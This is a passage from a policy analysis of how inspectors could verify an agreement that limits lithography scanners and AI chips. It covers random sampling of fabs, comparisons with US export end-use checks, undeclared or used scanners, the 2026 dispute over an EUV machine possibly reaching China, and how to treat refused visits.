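| Scanner missing for good, new draw every year | 30% | 51% | 66% | 83% | 97% |
| Scanner missing for good, no fab visited twice until all have had a visit | 30% | 60% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
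| 90 days of misuse every year, no lasting trace | 7% | 14% | 21% | 32% | 54% |

Taking turns works better if the scanner goes missing before the first draw, as this table assumes, because inspectors never waste a visit on a fab they have just seen. But a state that knew the rule could wait until inspectors had visited a fab in the first year, remove a scanner the next day and expect no further visit until the fourth year. Drawing from all 200 fabs every year avoids this, though some visits will be repeats.

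How many years the parties can safely wait depends on what the violator does in the meantime. If they draw a new sample every year, finding the missing scanner would take 3.3 rounds of inspections on average. An EUV scanner in a working secret fab could print over three million chips in that time, although getting the fab to work might take much of that period.

Parshall chose a two-year limit because covert training loses its value as chips and methods improve. The longest training run worth starting would take about 740 days under the slower progress expected with an agreement in force, but only about four and a half months at today's rates of progress. The two-year limit also suits scanners reasonably well, because undeclared chips become outdated too, though a scanner can keep making newer ones.

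To have a 95 percent chance of finding one missing scanner within two years, inspectors would need to visit 95 of the 200 fabs each year if they visited no fab twice. If they drew at random from all 200 fabs each year, they would need 156 visits a year, 61 more, but fabs inspected in the first year could be inspected again in the second.

### Should large fabs get more visits?

If inspectors gave every fab an equal chance of selection, most visits would go to small fabs. They could instead weight the draw by size, so that a fab with twice as many scanners would be twice as likely to get a visit.

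The most developed proposal of this kind concerns AI chips. Grunewald's summary, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a system in which importers of certain goods would have to hire a private audit firm, accredited by the American export-control agency BIS, to look for signs that the goods had been diverted. The institute estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, provided that sites with more chips were inspected more often.

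That adds up to 840 inspections a year and would cost about $2.5 million, or roughly $3,000 each. An earlier proposal by Schneider and colleagues required 5,000 inspections a year to detect smuggling with over 90 percent confidence, and only if the smuggled chips numbered in the thousands, enough for a supercomputer. Inspectors would have checked those chips one at a time, whereas a site visit can reveal far more because one building may hold thousands of chips.

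The 95 percent applies to a *random* chip, however, and most chips are at large sites. Suppose 950,000 of a million chips are in 300 large data centres and the other 50,000 are at 5,000 small sites with ten chips each. In six months, auditors could use their 420 inspections to visit all 300 data centres and 120 of the small sites. They would then have a just over 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip, but only a 2.4 percent chance if the chip was at a small site.

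A smuggler who knew the weights would set up many small customers and take chips from those rather than pick chips at random, so the average would be a poor guide to the smuggler's risk. Grunewald's system would still make large thefts from large data centres very risky. Whether that is enough depends on how many chips the small sites hold in total and how many of them one smuggler could control.

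Scanners have the same problem in a sharper form, because a single machine matters so much. An EUV scanner on a pilot line can print as many chips as one in a giant fab. With 60 visits a year to the 200 fabs, three ways of choosing them compare as follows:

| Method | Chance of a visit, each large fab | Chance of a visit, each small fab | Detection, random missing scanner | Detection, violator picks the safest fab |
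|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Weighted by number of scanners | 100% | 18% | 59% | 18% |
| At least 25% everywhere, the rest to large fabs | 58% | 25% | 42% | 25% |

Weighting by size almost doubles the probability of detecting a random loss, but it cuts the probability of detecting a careful violator from 30 to 18 percent. Keeping the weights secret would not help for long, because a state knows how many scanners each of its fabs has and could work out the pattern from a few years of visits.

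The number of visits can still vary by fab, because size matters more for misuse than for removal. The undeclared run of 1,000 wafers from the earlier example would add about 1.1 percent to the declared passes at a fab with six busy immersion scanners, but only 0.2 percent at a fab with 33. The run would be harder to detect from the counters at the large fab, and the staff there are less likely to wonder about a few extra carriers. Extra random visits to large fabs would make sense, even though a large fab is a bad place to remove a scanner from.

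A better method is to set a minimum visit rate for every fab before deciding where the remaining visits go. The parties would have to agree on the lowest detection probability they would accept at any site, then divide it by the identification probability to get the necessary chance of a visit. If they wanted at least 25 percent everywhere and inspectors recognised a violation 90 percent of the time, each fab would need a 28 percent chance of a visit each year, which takes 56 visits for 200 fabs. If evidence lasted only 90 days, visiting every fab once a year on a random date would give a detection probability of just under 25 percent even with perfect recognition, so the minimum would be about 200 visits.

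The sample sizes for EUV scanners already fix part of the plan. Because even one missing EUV machine matters, inspectors would have to visit all 30 fabs that have them every year. The remaining visits would determine the risk at the other 170:

| Chance of a yearly visit to each immersion-only fab | Visits to those fabs | Total with the 30 EUV fabs |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 30 | 60 |
| 50% | 85 | 115 |
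| 90% | 153 | 183 |
| 100% | 170 | 200 |

Going from 90 percent to complete coverage takes only 17 more trips, so there is little reason to leave any fab out of the yearly round when checking for missing scanners. Random selection is more useful for deciding when inspectors come and which fabs get a second or third visit.

### How do these totals compare with American export checks?

Four random visits a year to each of the 200 fabs would take 800 trips and give a 68 percent chance of catching 90 days of misuse that left no trace at a given fab. With ten scanners per fab and the times assumed above, this would take about 3,450 person-days, or 23 inspectors each spending 150 days a year on inspections. Printing tests and follow-up visits would add to this.

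These totals are within the range of what a single government agency already does. BIS carries out *end-use checks*, in which officials visit foreign buyers to see whether American exports are where they should be and are being used for the declared purpose. Grunewald puts the number at about 1,500 a year. This matches the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which reports 2,988 checks for fiscal 2022 and 2023 combined. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* shows an increase to 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, nearly all of them made after the goods had shipped.

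| Inspection plan for scanners | Visits per year | Share of BIS's 1,840 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of finding a missing scanner in two years, no repeats | 95 | 5% |
| Every EUV or immersion fab once | 200 | 11% |
| Every EUV or immersion fab four times | 800 | 43% |
| Every site once, including older DUV | 1,400 | 76% |

BIS had 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, and end-use checks are a small part of its work. Domestic inspectorates make many more visits. Parshall uses as a yardstick the American workplace-safety agency OSHA, which carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

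The comparison with end-use checks makes the scanner plan look easier than it is, because many of those checks involve a simpler question than what a fab has printed in the last three months. Access is another difficulty. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports that BIS made only 174 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024, for goods of every kind. That was 0.0097 percent of the year's 1.79 million exports there. If China has about 400 immersion scanners in 40 fabs, visiting each fab four times would take 160 trips, almost as many for this one type of machine as the United States made for everything it shipped there. Inspectors would also have to make these visits without warning.

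End-use checks aren't random either. BIS specialists select shipments that look risky and notify the foreign government, the company or both before the visit. Of the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, 38 found signs of a violation and officials could not complete another 94. BIS cited this combined share of nearly 20 percent as evidence that its checks work. The share suggests that the specialists can identify risky shipments, but it can't be used to estimate how many violations there were among the shipments they didn't select. BIS could estimate that by checking a random sample, though it would probably find fewer violations per visit.

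The auditors also asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it needed to check. BIS declined, arguing that an arbitrary target would push staff to meet the number at the expense of thorough reviews. The worry is reasonable, but without a target, the 1,840 checks have no stated detection probability. An inspectorate for scanners would have to choose a detection probability before it could tell whether 95 visits, or even 800, were enough.

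Inspectors would also have to make sure that the selected visits took place. Of 642 post-shipment checks selected for China and Hong Kong over five years, 23 never happened, and BIS managers learned of this only from the audit. If visits were missed at random, losing under 4 percent of them would barely change the calculated probabilities. But if operators could prevent visits by delaying a visa or claiming a safety problem, the missed visits would tend to be at fabs whose operators had something to hide. Inspectors would therefore have to reschedule every missed visit at the same fab, on a date unknown to the operator, instead of substituting a fab that was easier to visit.

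## What would random sampling miss?

The detection probabilities so far apply only if the offending scanner, or at least the fab that houses it, is on the inspectors' list. No sample from that list, however large, can include an undeclared machine. If there is a 50 percent chance that a state's illicit scanner is on the list, a plan designed for 90 percent detection has a 45 percent chance of finding it. Checking every declared scanner in the world would raise that only to 50 percent.

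The Non-Proliferation Treaty deals with part of this problem. According to the IAEA glossary, its safeguards apply to all nuclear material in the peaceful activities of a state without nuclear weapons, anywhere under its control. An agreement on scanners could likewise make an undeclared scanner a violation in itself. Inspectors would still have to find the scanner, but they wouldn't have to prove what it had printed.

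### How could a scanner stay off the list?

The simplest way to acquire an undeclared scanner is probably to buy a used one. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that auctions in China sold older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025. International banks regularly auction used chipmaking machines, according to its sources, and networks of intermediary companies sometimes hide who is buying parts. If a scanner was bought this way before an agreement took effect, the state could leave it out of its first declaration, and inspectors would have no earlier inventory to check the declaration against.

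Retired scanners are another weak point. If 5 percent of the estimated 1,670 immersion machines ASML has shipped are out of use, about 80 are in storage, stripped or scrapped. A state could keep a working machine and report it as scrapped, so inspectors would need proof of destruction, such as the remains of its lens.

A state could also build a scanner from parts. In their American Enterprise Institute report, Fedasiuk and Torres call smuggling a machine in pieces a real risk, but expect assembling one from separate components to be much harder and slower than buying a complete one. The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng uses projection lenses from Germany's Zeiss in its DUV scanners, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The newspaper's sources said such lenses could come from China's second-hand market, according to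 TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). Stanciuc reports in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026) that SMIC is testing the machine and that Huawei is testing it on its own production lines.

Nobody outside China has a reliable count of Chinese-built scanners. The state-owned company Aishengna has started making immersion machines, but it has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations, according to Potkin, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. It reportedly plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The Financial Times gives a figure of 12 for Yuliangsheng by the end of 2026. The two reports may describe the same programme, since Aishengna has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and shares its address. Their figures for 2026 differ by seven machines,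 which is more than the goal number of five that seemed defensible for immersion scanners. However, the Chinese machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's, so for now a missing one would matter less than a missing ASML machine.

Any of these scanners could end up in a fab that the state never declared. Ten EUV machines would draw about 13 megawatts, which might attract attention, but ten immersion machines would draw less than 2 megawatts, which would not stand out at an industrial site. A secret fab would also need many other machines and a steady supply of wafers and chemicals. Those purchases might be easier to find than the building.

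### Would other records reveal the gaps?

Scanner makers, customs offices and service companies keep records that inspectors could compare with a state's declaration. This takes no travel, so it can cover every machine instead of a sample. Each kind of record has its own gaps:

| Record | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Makers' sales and shipments | A delivered scanner that the state did not declare | Later resales, scanners built from parts, makers that withhold records |
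| Customs declarations | Imports of scanners and major parts | Mislabelled goods, machines built at home |
| Service visits and spare-part orders | A working scanner at an undeclared address | Work by independent engineers |
| Deliveries of lenses and light sources | More lenses than declared scanners can account for | Salvaged parts, new suppliers |

Lenses and light sources are worth tracking because so few companies make good ones. TrendForce names ASML's subsidiary Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton as the dominant makers of DUV light sources, although the Chinese company RSLaser now supplies them too. Inspectors could add up all the lenses ever delivered, then subtract those in declared scanners, spare-part stores and verified scrap. Any lenses left over would need an explanation. Nuclear accounting works this way for uranium, but no such accounts exist for lenses, and old records may be incomplete.

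The overlap between two lists can give a rough estimate of how many scanners are on neither. Suppose shipping records show 380 immersion scanners in a country, service records show 360, and 342 are on both. The service records then include 90 percent of the machines in the shipping records. If they also include 90 percent of all machines in the country, the total is 360/0.9, or 400. The two lists together contain 398, so two scanners are on neither.

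The estimate assumes that a scanner missing from one list is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. A state that wanted to hide a scanner would keep it off both, so the true number of missing machines could be much higher. Service records are also becoming less complete. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* describes independent engineers replacing wafer stages, optics and sensors with parts from unofficial suppliers. That work would not appear in ASML's own service records.

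### Did an EUV machine reach China?

The dispute that became public in June 2026 involved this kind of undeclared machine. According to *US tells ASML it’s concerned China may have top chip tool*, by Bloomberg's Hawkins and Leonard, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick had told ASML's leaders he was concerned that one of its EUV scanners might be in China. Other senior officials, speaking anonymously, made a different allegation, saying they had evidence that ASML had shipped China special equipment for transporting EUV machines, as well as components that could go into one. They refused to show this evidence because it was too sensitive, and would not say whether they had seen any sign of an actual EUV scanner there.

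ASML denied both allegations. After a meeting with Lutnick in April, it had already circulated its count of 314 operating and 26 decommissioned EUV machines in Washington and said none were in China. The company also argues that a 180-tonne machine that needs constant servicing could hardly move unnoticed, let alone run (Gore-Langton, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, 2026).

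Neither side appears to have published anything since then that would settle the matter. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said in June that any investigation would be up to the customs service and that the government had taken no action over the allegations. The public argument has since been about the MATCH Act, an American bill that predates the Bloomberg story and would restrict sales and servicing of immersion scanners in China. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that his government opposed the bill's reach beyond the United States and was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop it. The EU's trade chief, Maroš Šefčovič, has also raised concerns, according to The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML’s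 China business* (2026).

Random inspections of declared fabs in China would probably have found no smuggled EUV scanners, because nobody would install one where inspectors might see it. It would have been more useful to visit the sites where ASML's scanners are supposed to be and check whether any were missing. If one of the 314 operating machines had been gone, inspectors checking a random sample of 157 would have had a 50 percent chance of discovering it. Checking all 314 would have shown whether any operating machine was missing, but inspectors would also have had to find the 26 decommissioned machines. Those may be easier to divert, since removing them doesn't stop a production line.

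Inspectors would also have needed proof that ASML had built only 340 machines. Published sales suggest roughly the same total, but the 2023 figure is an estimate, and an error of even one machine would matter.

Even a perfect count would not have settled the allegation about components. ASML's denial covers only what ASML shipped, so it could still be true if a part left the company, changed owners twice and then reached China.

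### China's own EUV machine

Parts like these could end up in a Chinese machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype EUV scanner in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen early that year. According to people with knowledge of the project, the team salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

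The prototype had still not exposed a wafer by August 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). In October, Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). The same month, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a prototype 15-watt light source that was still three to five years from mass production (Li, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, 2026). ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV scanner within the next decade.

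Under a strict agreement, even a very slow scanner could matter. If output fell in proportion to the power of the light source, a scanner with a 15-watt source would make a fortieth of the million chips in the central EUV estimate, or about 25,000 a year, which is still more than the goal amount of 10,000. This calculation is generous because it assumes that the optics, uptime and yield would match those of an ASML machine, and the Shenzhen team has struggled most with obtaining good optics. An agreement would still have to cover the laboratories and workshops that build such machines, since a list based on ASML's deliveries would not include these scanners.

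### Could a state show one scanner at two fabs?

A complete list of scanners doesn't help if a state can present the same machine for two entries. The IAEA counters this kind of borrowing at fuel fabrication plants with simultaneous or short-notice random inspections.

At the assumed rates of one month per move for an immersion scanner and four for an EUV scanner, borrowing would only work between visits that were far apart. If two fabs each get exactly one visit a year on independent random dates, the state can keep its one scanner at the first fab and hope that inspectors go there first. It then moves the scanner to the second fab. For an immersion scanner, the chance that inspectors come in the right order and more than 30 days apart is

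½ × (335/365)² = 0.42

For an EUV scanner, the same calculation with 120 days gives 23 percent. The state would also have to change the serial numbers on the machine and its major parts between the visits.

Inspectors could prevent this by visiting all of a state's fabs in less time than a move takes. If China has 40 fabs with immersion scanners and each visit takes just over four person-days, nine inspectors could cover them in a month of working days. To keep the timing unpredictable, they could start the round on a random date and make a few extra visits during the rest of the year. The chance of a second visit to the first fab would also make any move risky.

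Parts and evidence can move faster than whole machines. A state could move one laser between two stripped scanners so that both pass inspections a few weeks apart. Staff could also hand inspectors a wafer from a working scanner and claim it came from the dummy next to it. To prevent this, inspectors would have to watch the exposure and keep the wafer in sight until they had measured it.

### What if the visits stop being random?

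Random inspection dates protect against a violator only while they stay secret. Four visits a year have a 68 percent chance of catching 90 days of misuse at a given fab. If an official leaked all four dates to the violator in January, that chance would fall to 0.3 percent even if inspectors made every visit, because the schedule would almost certainly leave 90 days in a row without one.

The safest approach is to hold a new draw every morning, as in the enrichment example, so that there is no list of dates to steal. Travel arrangements can still reveal an inspection in advance. An inspector who needs a new visa for each trip effectively gives the state notice, and export-control inspectors already need China's permission. Long-term visas or an office in the country would help. Inspectors could also book more trips than they need and choose the fab after landing.

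A delay at the border or the gate should count as notice of the same length, because it has the same effect. If one of the four visits starts a day late, the operator can clear out undeclared wafers before inspectors enter. Only three visits then count toward finding such wafers, and the detection probability falls from 68 to 57 percent. All four still count in a search for a missing immersion scanner, because nobody can return one in a day.

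Refusals are harder to account for because they may be related to cheating. Suppose a state has 40 fabs, inspectors try to visit them all, and three refuse. A fab with a violation had a 37-in-40 chance of being visited, or 92.5 percent, if refusals have nothing to do with cheating, but no chance if the violator always refuses. Inspectors who left out the three fabs, or replaced them with more cooperative ones, would report 92.5 percent when the true chance might be zero.

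A refused visit should therefore count as no inspection when calculating the detection probability, and as an unresolved alarm in the report on the state. Not every refusal should be treated as a violation, because honest fabs also have accidents and strikes. Suppose 1 percent of fabs are cheating, honest fabs refuse 2 percent of visits and cheating fabs refuse half. One refusal then raises the probability that a fab is cheating from 1 to about 20 percent, and a second raises it to 86 percent if the two refusals are independent.

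A workable rule would be for inspectors to return within a few days of a first refusal and treat a second refusal as a detection. With 800 visits a year, honest fabs would refuse about 16 first visits, but they would refuse twice in a row only about once every three years. A cheating fab could still use the first refusal to gain a few days, enough to remove wafers but not to bring back a scanner. An honest fab might also refuse twice because of a lasting problem, such as a long strike, so the parties would need a way to hear that defence.

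### Is it still worth inspecting declared EUV scanners?

Random sampling is arguably inadequate for EUV. Even one machine matters, and inspectors would have to check 90 percent of the fleet to have a 90 percent chance of finding a problem with a single machine. The allegations of June 2026 also concerned a machine and parts that would not have been on any Chinese list to sample from. If ASML's remote connection works as the company describes, it may reveal the removal of a declared scanner before inspectors do.

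But without inspections, a state could divert a working scanner, which is faster than building one. The Chinese EUV project has involved thousands of engineers, and after six years it had produced no chips. One diverted ASML scanner in an equipped fab could print a million chips a year. Inspections that prevent diversion could delay a violator by years, even if they never detect an undeclared machine. They would also deter a government with no realistic prospect of building its own scanner. Inspectors can get this benefit by counting every declared EUV scanner, and the fleet is small enough that they have little reason to rely on a sample.

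Incomplete lists may be the bigger problem for immersion scanners. Used machines are on the market, independent engineers can upgrade them, and Chinese companies are starting to make new ones. A state that faced a 90 percent chance of detection for diverting a declared scanner and a 20 percent chance for quietly buying an old one would buy the old one, and raising the 90 percent to 99 would not change that decision. Beyond a certain point, an inspectorate would do better to trace lenses and resales than to visit more declared fabs.
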